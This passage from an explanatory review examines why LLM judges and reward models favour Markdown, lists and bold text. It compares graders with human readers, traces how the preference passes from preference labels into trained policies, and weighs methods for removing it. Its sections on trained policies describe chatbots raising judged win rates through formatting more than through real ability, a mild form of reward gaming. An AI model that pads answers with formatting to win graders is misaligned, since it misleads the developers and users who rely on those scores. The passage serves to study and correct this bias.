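| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

A preference for longer answers doesn't explain all of these scores. When Soumik gave the judges pairs in which one answer was just a longer version of the other, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. But Claude still had one of the strongest preferences for Markdown.

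On average, the preference for Markdown was strongest for factual questions and mathematics, and it almost disappeared for creative writing. But Llama showed little preference for Markdown in mathematics, and both Gemini models still favoured it in creative writing. Each topic score comes from only ten pairs, so if a judge's verdict on one pair changed in both orders, the score would move by up to 0.2.

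The pattern may reflect a real benefit of formatting, since numbered steps should help more in a calculation than in a poem. Soumik acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real readability advantage in technical answers, which makes it hard to call the whole preference bias. But if good technical answers in a judge's training data usually had Markdown, the judge could have learned to favour it there whether or not it helped readers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much readers' own preferences vary by topic.

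Soumik's comparison with people is too small to break down by topic. The two annotators compared only 30 of the pairs, which would leave 12 verdicts per topic even if the pairs were evenly spread. One annotator chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

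The 57% comes from 60 verdicts, so its margin of error is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{60}} \approx 0.125$$

The true rate for these two people could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 70%. Even 70% is below the rates of four judges. But this range accounts only for chance variation in the two people's verdicts, not for how much other readers would differ from them. Caoui's analysis of Chatbot Arena suggests that users' tastes in formatting vary a lot. In addition, one of the annotators was Soumik, who knew what the test was for.

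The judges' rates on these 30 pairs may also be unusually high. Llama's verdicts on them give a score of +0.70, compared with +0.40 on all 50 pairs in both orders. Without ties, +0.40 would mean that Llama chose Markdown 70% of the time, just within the range for the two annotators. The gap for the Gemini models and Claude is harder to explain this way, since their overall scores would correspond to 84% to 88% without ties.

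### Why the two comparisons with people conflict

People favoured structure in 89.5% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs but in only 57% of Soumik's verdicts. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted. Soumik counted every verdict separately, while Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three judgements on each pair, which makes a preference look stronger. If each reader independently has a 75% chance of preferring the list, the majority of three will prefer it 84% of the time.

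Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement figures allow an estimate of how often individual participants favoured structure. After they left out pairs with ties or fully split votes, average agreement was 80.7%, counting a unanimous pair as 100% and a two-to-one split as 67%. About 42% of the pairs must therefore have been unanimous, and in each of the others one person in three disagreed. If the majority favoured structure in 89.5% of these pairs, individual participants favoured it 70% to 77% of the time, depending on how many of the unanimous votes were for the plain version.

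That reduces the gap between the two studies from about 32 points to between 13 and 20. The low end of this estimate matches the high end of the range for Soumik's annotators, so the human results may be compatible.

The instructions could explain some of the remaining difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses" and to justify their choices in detail. When two answers say the same thing, people following these instructions have little to write about except the formatting. Soumik asked annotators which answer they would prefer to read and use. Neither task is quite like ordinary reading, but the first seems more likely to exaggerate people's taste for structure.

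The questions differed too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used only short questions, most of which probably asked for information. A fifth of Soumik's full set asked for creative writing, where even the judges showed little preference for Markdown. If people also prefer Markdown less in creative writing, those questions would lower their average preference for it. An apparent error in the prompt Bharadwaj and colleagues used to make plain versions might also have left some of them awkward to read, which would make the structured versions look better.

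Finally, Bharadwaj and colleagues report the close match on structure for reward models, whereas all of Soumik's graders were LLM judges. Reward models could therefore match people's preference for structure while some LLM judges exceed it.

### Why a higher percentage is not always an excess

Even if both sets of human figures were exact, a judge could choose lists more often than individual readers do without overvaluing them, as an accurate reward model can. If 75% of readers prefer the list about leaves, a judge that has to pick the better answer should pick the list every time.

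The same could be true of Soumik's pairs. If 57% of readers preferred Markdown in every pair, a judge that always chose Markdown would agree with the majority every time. If most readers preferred Markdown in some pairs and prose in others, a judge that chose Markdown 97% of the time would disagree with the majority on many pairs. Two annotators are too few to show which is the case, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

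The judges could also have declared a tie, a sensible verdict when readers split almost evenly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude never did so on these 30 pairs. They may not have chosen the wrong side, but they treated a difference that barely mattered to two readers as decisive. A developer who ranks chatbots by these verdicts would give Markdown much more credit than those readers would.

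A reward model's bonus should be compared with the bonus that would reproduce people's individual choices. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 70% to 77% estimated from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study corresponds to a bonus of about 0.85 to 1.2, which would make the 1.0 in the example about leaves about right. Soumik's 57% corresponds to only 0.28, and the estimates from Chatbot Arena votes were lower still, so by those figures 1.0 would be far too large.

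Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues report the average gap in points between the two versions, so their tests can't show whether any particular reward model over-rewards lists. They do show that the preference for lists varies too much between graders for all of them to match the same human taste accurately.

### When formatting makes a worse answer win

The correctness standard avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can take pairs in which one answer is better and check whether formatting makes the judge prefer the worse one, so they don't need to know how much readers like lists.

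Zhang and colleagues give two examples with GPT-4 as the judge. In one, a user asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers gave the correct length of 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal notation. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. In the second example, bold text and a numbered list reversed its verdict on a speculative question about the last word anyone will ever speak. These examples show that such reversals happen, but not how often, and neither involves a false answer beating a true one.

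Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured what share of a grader's originally correct verdicts became wrong when the formatting changed. They started with pairs in which human labellers had preferred one answer. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove attractive formatting from the preferred answer and add it to the other, and told it to keep everything else the same as far as possible. They excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

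The formatting test had 304 pairs and 18 graders. The table shows half of them.

| Grader | Correct on the original pairs | Correct verdicts that formatting overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (LLM judge) | 86.2% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini (LLM judge) | 86.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (LLM judge) | 85.9% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 87.8% | 22.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 82.2% | 20.4% |
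| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 82.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 82.2% | 40.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (reward model) | 80.9% | 46.8% |
| Auto-J-13B (language model trained to judge) | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Formatting overturned between 12% and 62% of correct verdicts, depending on the grader. Accuracy on the original pairs is a poor guide to how well a grader resists formatting. Three reward models were equally accurate at 82.2%, but one lost twice as many of its correct verdicts as another. As in Zhang and colleagues' test, all the graders saw the same pairs, so such differences must come from how developers built the graders.

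Formatting overturned about 115 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2's 246 correct verdicts here. The model was also one of the four reward models that, as a group, matched people's taste for structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. Both results can be true because a bonus for structure that matches readers' tastes can still outweigh a real difference in quality.

Zhou and colleagues' design may also make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. If the list was originally only in the better answer, moving it to the worse one removes a bonus from one score and adds it to the other, so a bonus of 1.0 would change the gap between the two scores by 2.0.

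Another problem is that "worse" here means less popular with the labellers, who may have chosen partly by layout. If a labeller preferred an answer because its numbered steps were easy to follow, a grader may be right to change its verdict when the other answer has the numbered steps instead.

To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the rewritten answers, and kept only the 304 of the original 500 pairs in which its choice still matched the labellers'. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for Markdown of Soumik's five judges. The filter probably removed some pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, but also some in which formatting had led Gemini to the wrong choice. Those pairs are the most likely to cause errors in other graders, so the rates in the table could be too low.

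Some verdicts may also have changed by chance, and Zhou and colleagues did not correct for this. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) did so in tests of other biases in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between the two runs. The lack of a correction matters most for a grader like JudgeLM-7B, which was right on only 54.9% of the original formatting pairs. Many of its correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, so some would have changed anyway.

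Chance is less likely to explain the better graders' reversals. Zhou and colleagues used the same rewriting model to add authoritative references or emotional language to the worse answer. These changes overturned 3.6% and 4.7% of correct verdicts by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, while formatting overturned 20.4%. If chance or careless rewriting caused most of the reversals, the first two figures should be higher. This is only a rough check, because removing Markdown can alter an answer more than changing its tone does, as the large drop in length in RM-Bench's safety questions showed.

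Formatting also overturned more correct verdicts than length did in six of the seven reward models. In Chatbot Arena votes, however, length mattered much more than lists, headings or bold text. This hints that reward models give formatting more weight relative to length than people do. The evidence is weak because Zhou and colleagues built their length and formatting pairs differently, and an effect on the odds of winning a vote isn't the same as a share of overturned verdicts.

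Zhou and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rewritten pairs, so it is also unclear how many people would have made the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Humans or LLMs as the judge?* (2024), in which rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges. An error of this kind therefore does not prove that automated judges favour formatting more than people do, since a grader could have learned it from labellers who made the same error.

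### Judges from 2026

Most of the graders in these tests date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Lukassen and colleagues compared seven LLM judges from 2024 and 2026 with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They tested nine known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers that most people supposedly prefer, but did not test formatting.

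The typed decision models were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges. All eight changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which the 2026 judges hardly did. Of the changes tested, emotional tone is perhaps the closest to formatting, because it changes how an answer comes across and isn't meant to change its substance. A typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone.

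These models cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 LLM judges, so developers have a reason to use them on a large scale. Most are language models fine-tuned to return probabilities, and Lukassen and colleagues describe reward models as their closest relatives. Because these models are sensitive to tone, there is some reason to check whether they are sensitive to layout too.

Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of the biases mainly changed verdicts the typed decision models had been unsure about. If formatting works the same way, it would change the outcome of close comparisons but rarely make a clearly bad answer win.

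The better results for the 2026 LLM judges don't show that their bias towards lists has weakened. The order of the answers already had almost no effect on Soumik's judges, with scores of at most 0.04 when the two answers were identical, but four of the five still strongly favoured Markdown.

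## How a preference for lists passes from labels into trained models

Graders treat the same lists so differently that their preferences must depend partly on how developers build the graders. A preference for lists may not have started with people. It can pass from the labels to a reward model and then to a policy, and it may stay the same or grow stronger at each step.

### Lists in chosen and rejected answers

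Zhang and colleagues counted how often lists appeared in the chosen and rejected answers of four preference datasets. The last column of the table shows how much longer the chosen answers were on average.

| Dataset | Labeller | Lists in chosen answers | Lists in rejected answers | Extra length of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 38.8% | 31.7% | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7% | 50.0% | 36% |
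| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.5% | 27.9% | 13% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 15.0% | 10.8% | 19% |

Chosen answers had more lists than rejected ones in every set. If the two answers in a pair used lists independently, the figures would mean that an answer with a list beat one without 58% of the time in the Arena, 62% in AlpacaEval and 58% in UltraFeedback. The true rates are probably higher, because some questions lead any chatbot to use a list, so the same gap has to come from fewer pairs in which only one answer has a list.

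Zhang and colleagues use these figures to claim that GPT-4 typically favours lists more strongly than people do. The claim fits AlpacaEval, but in UltraFeedback GPT-4 favoured lists no more than the Arena's voters did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, which depend less on format than a general preference does.

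The datasets also contain different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the labeller's effect. AlpacaEval pairs answers from 258 models with GPT-4's own, and it has the largest gap in both length and lists. GPT-4 may have been choosing longer answers, or answers from better models, that happened to contain lists. A fair comparison would need people and GPT-4 to label the same pairs.

### Who labelled the Skywork data

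In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the four reward models that matched people's preference for structure were all trained on the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference. To find the source of that preference, the researchers examined 2,500 of the dataset's answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. Models made most of these choices, although the researchers describe them as the choices of human annotators.

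*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the collection's 81,973 pairs. The reward model ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of them, or 73%, and GPT-4 labelled another 10%. The remaining 17% are listed as human, but nearly half of those come from a safety dataset that the developers turned into pairs by a rule, without anyone comparing the two answers. The refusal became the chosen answer if the request was harmful and the rejected answer if it was harmless. That leaves 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total, in which people rated the answers for helpfulness.

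Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version with 77,012 pairs. ArmoRM labelled at least 71% of these, even if every pair dropped since the first version was one it had labelled. If their sample of 2,500 pairs is typical, only about 230 of its labels came from people's ratings, too few to reveal much about human taste.

ArmoRM is an odd source for a preference for lists, because it was almost exactly neutral about them in Zhang and colleagues' test on same-content pairs. The 65.5% may therefore reflect something that comes with lists, such as bold text, which ArmoRM strongly prefers, or length. Lists may also have accompanied better content. About half of ArmoRM's pairs are maths problems, and a solution in numbered steps may be more likely to be complete.

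A tendency of stronger chatbots to use more lists can't explain much of the imbalance, at least in ArmoRM's pairs, because the same Llama model wrote both answers in each pair. It wrote five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer.

Labels from models can also contain errors that a human labeller would be less likely to make. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger ones. Because they expected larger models to write better answers, they suspected a bias and subtracted 0.1 from all the small model's scores. Developers have no such expectation about answers with lists, so a similar error about lists would be harder to notice.

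The RLHFlow collection is similar to Skywork. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half the labels for its roughly 700,000 pairs, and various language models wrote about 90% of the answers.

### What a reward model takes from its labels

Some reward models seem to copy the imbalances in their labels closely. FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow collection, where chosen answers had more lists, bold text, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure" than rejected ones, but fewer emojis and exclamation marks. Between answers with the same content, it rewards the first four features and penalises the last two. Arena voters chose answers with emojis slightly more often than not, so FsfairX seems to have learned the pattern in its own data rather than a preference all readers share.

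The preferences of Zephyr, a chatbot trained on UltraFeedback, match its training labels less closely. Zephyr prefers exclamation marks, but in Zhang and colleagues' figures they are more common in UltraFeedback's rejected answers (24.0%) than in its chosen ones (22.5%). Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe this preference as consistent with the training data. The mismatch may arise because Zephyr's scores, unlike a standard reward model's, come from comparing it with an earlier version of itself.

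Comparisons like these can't prove that the labels are responsible, because the models differ in other ways. To test the effect of the labels directly, Zhang and colleagues took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which GPT-4 had scored one answer clearly higher than the other, and deleted every example containing a list. They then added a small number of same-content pairs in which the list was always the chosen answer, trained a new reward model on each mixture, and tested it on 200 other same-content pairs.

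| Training data | How often the reward model chose the list |
|---|---|
| No lists | 51.0% |
| 0.14% list-favouring pairs added | 71.5% |
| 0.35% added | 74.0% |
| 0.70% added | 77.5% |
| 1.40% added | 79.5% |
| Ordinary UltraFeedback, lists included | 92.5% |

The first row shows that the reward model has almost no preference for lists until it learns one from the labels, even though it started from Llama-3-8B-it, a chatbot that puts lists in about 57% of its answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that reward models take on some values from the language models they start from. But at least in this experiment, the chatbot's habit of writing lists did not become a preference for them in the reward model.

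Very few examples can create the preference. If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs, and adding them moved the rate by 20 points. Adding the next 900 moved it by only 8 more points, and the differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be partly due to chance.

So few pairs can have such a large effect because they are unusually easy to learn from. The two answers in each pair differ only in the list, and the list always wins, so nothing else could explain the labels. The pairs also include no examples of plain answers beating lists, which would limit the bonus. In ordinary data, a list might win because its content was better, and plain answers win many comparisons. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are, but a hundred ordinary labels would probably teach a model much less about lists.

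Ordinary datasets make up for this with their size. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so the gap between 34.5% and 27.9% means that when only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer won about 4,000 more times than it lost. A reward model trained on the unfiltered data chose lists more consistently than any of the models trained with added pairs.

GPT-4 wrote all the labels in that data, so a strong preference for lists can form without people labelling anything. This rules out the simplest inheritance explanation, in which the preference always comes directly from hurried human labellers. But people may still be the original source, if GPT-4 picked up their taste for lists in training and passed it on. That would explain the similar imbalances in UltraFeedback and the Arena. The imbalances would also be similar if better answers simply tend to contain lists, and both people and GPT-4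 recognise the better answers.

The rise from a modest imbalance to 92.5% does not prove that the reward model enlarged the preference, because even a small bonus decides every otherwise equal pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues claim that training magnifies imbalances in the labels, based on an average over five features. On average, having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with being preferred by the reward models and −0.12 with being preferred by people. However, this average depends heavily on features such as jargon and vagueness. The reward models matched people on structure, so the study gives little reason to think that training enlarged the preference for lists.

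### Shortcuts that no labeller intended

Part of the reward for lists may be a reward for length. Wang and colleagues cite research in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in public datasets, and reward models trained on those datasets developed a strong preference for length. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each of 74,508 Skywork pairs contributed to a reward model's reliance on style. Pairs in which the chosen answer had more bullets contributed slightly more, but this pattern disappeared among the 17,029 pairs in which the two answers had almost the same number of words.

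This suggests that a reward model trained on Skywork learns much of its preference for lists from pairs in which the list was also the longer answer. Length can't fully explain the preference, because reward models trained on the same collection still strongly preferred structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, which were meant to keep other features the same. Wang and colleagues also measured reliance on style with RM-Bench, where length and Markdown often change together, so their estimates may better detect the effect of length.

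Human labels can produce shortcuts too. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of two human-labelled datasets. For each pair, they compared how well the model predicted the label with and without that pair in its training data.

In one dataset, the answers came from 21 chatbots, and the reward models relied heavily on signs of which chatbot had written an answer. In the other, all the answers to any one question came from the same chatbot, so the models couldn't use that shortcut. There they had memorised something about how the researchers recruited the labellers, since they did badly on unseen labels from people who mostly joined in a second wave of recruitment. Formatting was also repeatedly among the features that distinguished the answers in that dataset.

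The reward models tended to rely on simple cues, such as length, when judging pairs they hadn't seen. They mostly memorised the exceptions, in which people had preferred a shorter answer. Verhoeven and colleagues did not measure this for lists, and their results are correlational. But if reward models treat lists as they treat length, a model could fit its human labels well and still overrate lists on new questions. Training would then amplify a preference that came from people.

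This kind of shortcut is hard to notice if the test data contain it too. Sun and colleagues point out that in the easiest comparisons in RM-Bench, the correct answer is usually the better formatted one, which makes reward models look more accurate than they are. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for surface features separating chosen from rejected answers. The paper reports the opposite pattern in one part of RewardBench 2, another test for reward models, where length and formatting mostly marked the rejected answers. A reward model that penalized formatting would therefore do well there.

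Cues near the start of an answer are often enough to predict a label. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the answers in the Skywork data at various points and trained reward models on the beginnings that remained. A model trained on full answers was 75.9% accurate on a standard test, compared with 76.4% for one trained on the first 40% of each answer and 69.9% for one trained on the first 25%.

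A heading or the first item of a list usually appears early enough to serve as such a cue. Many signs of quality, such as a refusal or a wrong first step, also appear that early, and Qi and colleagues did not separate them from formatting. Their result is also weak evidence about hurried people who judge an answer by its opening, because ArmoRM, a reward model, produced most of the Skywork labels.

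### A bonus that the labels leave open

Training can also produce a preference for a format that is absent from the labels. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues report that chatbots they were training for commercial products kept writing in one format whatever the user had asked for. By format they mean a genre, such as an advertisement, a poem or a technical article. The cause they propose could also apply to lists.

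In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two scores matters, so any constant C added to the scores of both answers to a question cancels out. The labels therefore don't constrain C, which can differ from one question to another. This would be harmless if C depended only on the question, but the reward model takes the question and answer together as input, so C may come to depend on a format that all the answers to that question share.

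Suppose that in the training data, both answers to a request for instructions are always lists, and both answers to a request for advice are always paragraphs. A reward model could add 2 points to every list without changing any prediction, because either both answers in a pair would get the points or neither would. If the chatbot then answers a request for advice with a list during policy training, that list gets 2 points that a paragraph would not, although no labeller ever preferred a list to a paragraph.

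In an example from Wang, Shi and colleagues, a user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model scored a technical article higher than an advertisement (−3.01 against −3.15), even though the article was in the wrong format. When the researchers trained a reward model to estimate the constant separately, it ranked the advertisement first.

This mechanism can explain only part of the reward for lists. Many real pairs compare a list with a plain answer, and the bonus doesn't cancel in those pairs, so the labels limit it. An unconstrained bonus also needn't favour lists. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained without lists could have ended up with any bonus, but it was nearly neutral. The mechanism is most likely to matter when one chatbot writes both answers to a question and tends to give them the same layout.

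### From the reward model to the policy

A policy can enlarge a preference simply by choosing among its own drafts. In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose each of eight drafts has a 50% chance of being a list, independently of the others, and the bonus for a list outweighs any difference in quality. The chatbot will return a plain answer only if all eight drafts are plain:

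$$P(\text{list}) = 1 - 0.5^8 = \frac{255}{256} \approx 99.6\%$$

Zhang and colleagues measured a much smaller effect. They had Llama-3-8B-it write up to 256 drafts per question, and used a reward model trained on added pairs that favoured both lists and bold text. The share of answers with lists rose from 57.1% with one draft to 64.4% with 256. If the assumptions in the example had held, the share with 256 drafts would have been almost 100%.

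Both assumptions are probably wrong. Differences in content often outweigh the bonus for lists, so a good plain draft can still be chosen. The drafts also aren't independent, because a chatbot may always use a list when asked for a recipe and almost never when asked for a poem. If it always used lists for 57% of questions and never for the rest, choosing among a million drafts for each question would still leave lists in 57% of the answers.

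Selecting a draft changes only what the user sees, while training changes how the chatbot writes. Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Offline DPO uses one set of comparisons prepared before training, while iterative DPO works in rounds, with the latest version of the chatbot writing new answers for each round. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the chatbot writes new answers throughout training and is adjusted in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

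The last two are online methods, so the reward model keeps scoring the policy's latest drafts. If the policy starts using more lists, the next batch of drafts contains more lists to reward.

All three methods started from a version of Llama 3 that used lists in 27% of its answers and almost never used bold text. The reward model was again one that had learned to favour lists and bold text. As measures of quality, the table also shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length, and the policy's score on a school maths test.

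| Policy | Answers with lists | Answers with bold text | GPT-4 win rate | Maths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 4.2% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 26.9% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods amplify formatting more than offline ones. The evidence is clear for bold text, which both online methods increased far more than offline DPO did. For lists, the evidence comes mainly from iterative DPO. Its first round used a third of the questions and raised formatting about as much as the whole offline run. The PPO model used lists only 2 points more often than the offline DPO model, a gap that could be chance. The runs also differed in other ways, including how strongly they penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point.

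The increases are large, but much smaller than the ideal formula for policy training predicts for a sizeable bonus. With the penalty used for DPO, a bonus of only 0.08 would produce the 44.8% that offline DPO reached. Either the effective bonus was small, or training stopped well before reaching the ideal result.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased the reward model used in these runs. They also report results for two policies that other developers trained from the same starting model, using reward models trained on larger, ordinary datasets. The policy trained with iterative DPO used lists in 48.7% of its answers and the one trained with PPO used them in 57.4%, so ordinary reward models can increase lists just as much. This time PPO produced more lists than iterative DPO, which suggests that the reward model can matter more than the training method.

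Training can increase a policy's use of lists even when the reward model seems neutral toward them. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it by offline DPO with four reward models, including the one that chose lists 51% of the time. All four policies used more lists and bold text than before training.

Lists may have increased because the reward model rewarded something that tends to accompany them, such as length or thoroughness. Same-content pairs remove such differences on purpose, so they can't detect this indirect reward, and a neutral result on them doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep its formatting unchanged. An increase in lists also doesn't prove that the reward model has a formatting bias, and the increase might even be deserved if the lists came with more thorough answers.

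The quality measures suggest that training improved how good the answers seemed more than it improved the policies' abilities. The win rate as judged by GPT-4 doubled or tripled, while the maths score changed by less than 4 points, falling under PPO, and the coding score hardly changed. Better explanations or advice wouldn't necessarily raise maths and coding scores, so some of the higher win rate may be deserved. But GPT-4 itself tends to favour lists and bold text, and this version of the win rate adjusts only for length, so some of the gain probably came from the formatting.

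## What happens when the reward for formatting is removed

If graders reward lists because lists make answers better, a grader that stops rewarding them should get worse at recognising good answers. Under the other two explanations, it should get no worse. Researchers have tried several ways of removing the reward. Each is a fair test of these predictions only if it really removes the reward and the researchers then measure something that would get worse if lists were useful.

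### Separate scores for quality and lists

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer two scores, one for quality (r_Q) and one for the formatting pattern (r_P). The sum of the two has to predict the preference labels, so the usual Bradley–Terry penalty becomes:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big[(r_Q + r_P)_{\text{chosen}} - (r_Q + r_P)_{\text{rejected}}\big]$$

This penalty doesn't determine which score should carry the taste for lists. A correlation penalty does that:

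$$L_{\text{corr}} = |\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_P, n)$$

Here n is the number of list items in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to the number of list items and the pattern score rises with that number. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. After training, the pattern score can be thrown away. If an ordinary reward model scores the list about leaves 1.0 higher than the paragraph, the new model can put that 1.0 into the pattern score, so the two answers tie on quality.

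According to the paper's text, the evaluation keeps the pattern score, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Training makes that score rise with every list item, so a grader using it alone should choose the list nearly every time, but the model in the evaluation was close to neutral.

The table shows how often each model chose the list when both answers had the same content. It also shows each model's accuracy in the four categories of RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

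| Training | List chosen | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two scores, weight 0.1 | 54.0% | 98.4% | 72.9% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Two scores, weight 0.2 | 54.0% | 97.5% | 71.3% | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| Pairs with lists or bold text deleted | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

The two-score models in the table skip the correlation penalty for batches where no answer has a list, because the correlation is unstable there. Without this adjustment, a weight of 0.2 lowered accuracy in every category, by up to 7 points.

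Deleting every pair that contained a list or bold text made the model almost as neutral, but it removed 57% of the training data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The missing data is a more likely cause of that drop than ignoring lists, because the two-score models ignored lists nearly as well without that drop. Zhang and colleagues don't report deleting a random 57% of the pairs, which would have tested this explanation.

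The steady accuracy of the two-score models shows that they could still judge content. It does not show that lists were worthless, because RewardBench could hardly measure their value. Only one answer has a list in about 12% of the safety pairs, 4% of the hard chat pairs and 0.5% of the reasoning pairs, and Zhang and colleagues removed those pairs before scoring. In the remaining pairs, either both answers had lists or neither did, so a bonus for having a list would cancel out whether or not lists helped readers.

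The correlation penalty could also bias the model against lists. If answers with lists tend to be more thorough, an accurate quality score should rise with the number of list items, but the penalty discourages this. The model might compensate by scoring lists too low. It would then choose the list in fewer than half of the same-content pairs, but it chose the list in 54% of them, so there is no sign of this bias.

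Removing the bonus changed how the reward model ranked eight chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first, and Llama 3 70B fell three places to fifth. Without human votes on the same answers, it is unclear which ranking was better.

### Retraining on lists that lose

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the reward models further on extra pairs of answers. To make these, they took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer was structured, had GPT-4o add structure to the rejected answer, and kept the plain answer as the winner. They did the same for their other four features and mixed in some pairs from Chatbot Arena.

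The reward models' preferences then differed from people's less often on vagueness (by 22.8 percentage points), jargon (17.1) and length (3.4). On structure, they differed more often, with the rate rising from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increase to overcorrection, since the models had already favoured structure as often as people did. This could happen because the structured answer loses in every new pair, so a model can predict the labels better by scoring structure lower, even where readers want a list.

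This is the most direct evidence that removing the reward does harm, at least as measured by people's preferences. It is not strong, because the human comparison covered only 100 pairs, so a rise of 4.7 points is about five pairs, and its instructions drew people's attention to formatting. The same training might have improved a grader that did favour lists too much, as it improved the models on jargon.

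A developer who looked only at the standard checks would have missed the problem and concluded that the retraining had worked. Average disagreement over the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

Zhou and colleagues also trained graders to reject appealing answers, but added errors to those answers. They had GPT-4o write extra answers that contained subtle mistakes and emphasised a feature such as attractive formatting, citations or a confident tone. GPT-4o then checked that the original answer was better, and they dropped the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check. They trained a reward model to score the original answer above all the flawed ones, and rewarded an LLM judge for correct verdicts.

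For a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct verdicts that appealing features overturned fell from 31.2% to 9.3%. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell only from 79.8% to 77.2%. On the altered pairs, where the appealing feature had moved to the worse answer, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 83.7%, making it higher than on the unaltered pairs.

One possible reason is that the model overcorrected. A model that had learned to distrust attractive answers would do especially well when the attractive answer was wrong. Another is that the rewriting made some of the worse answers easier to spot. Testing the model on pairs of answers that differ only in formatting could distinguish between these explanations, since an overcorrected model would usually choose the plain version. Zhou and colleagues report only combined results for all the features after training, so the effect on formatting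 alone is unknown.

Too much of this training lowers a judge's general accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained an LLM judge with one pair of the new kind for every four ordinary pairs, and then with equal numbers of each. With equal numbers, the judge was no more resistant (11.9% of its correct verdicts were overturned, against 10.8% with the smaller share), and its accuracy on RMB, a general test for graders, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

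### Correcting a finished reward model

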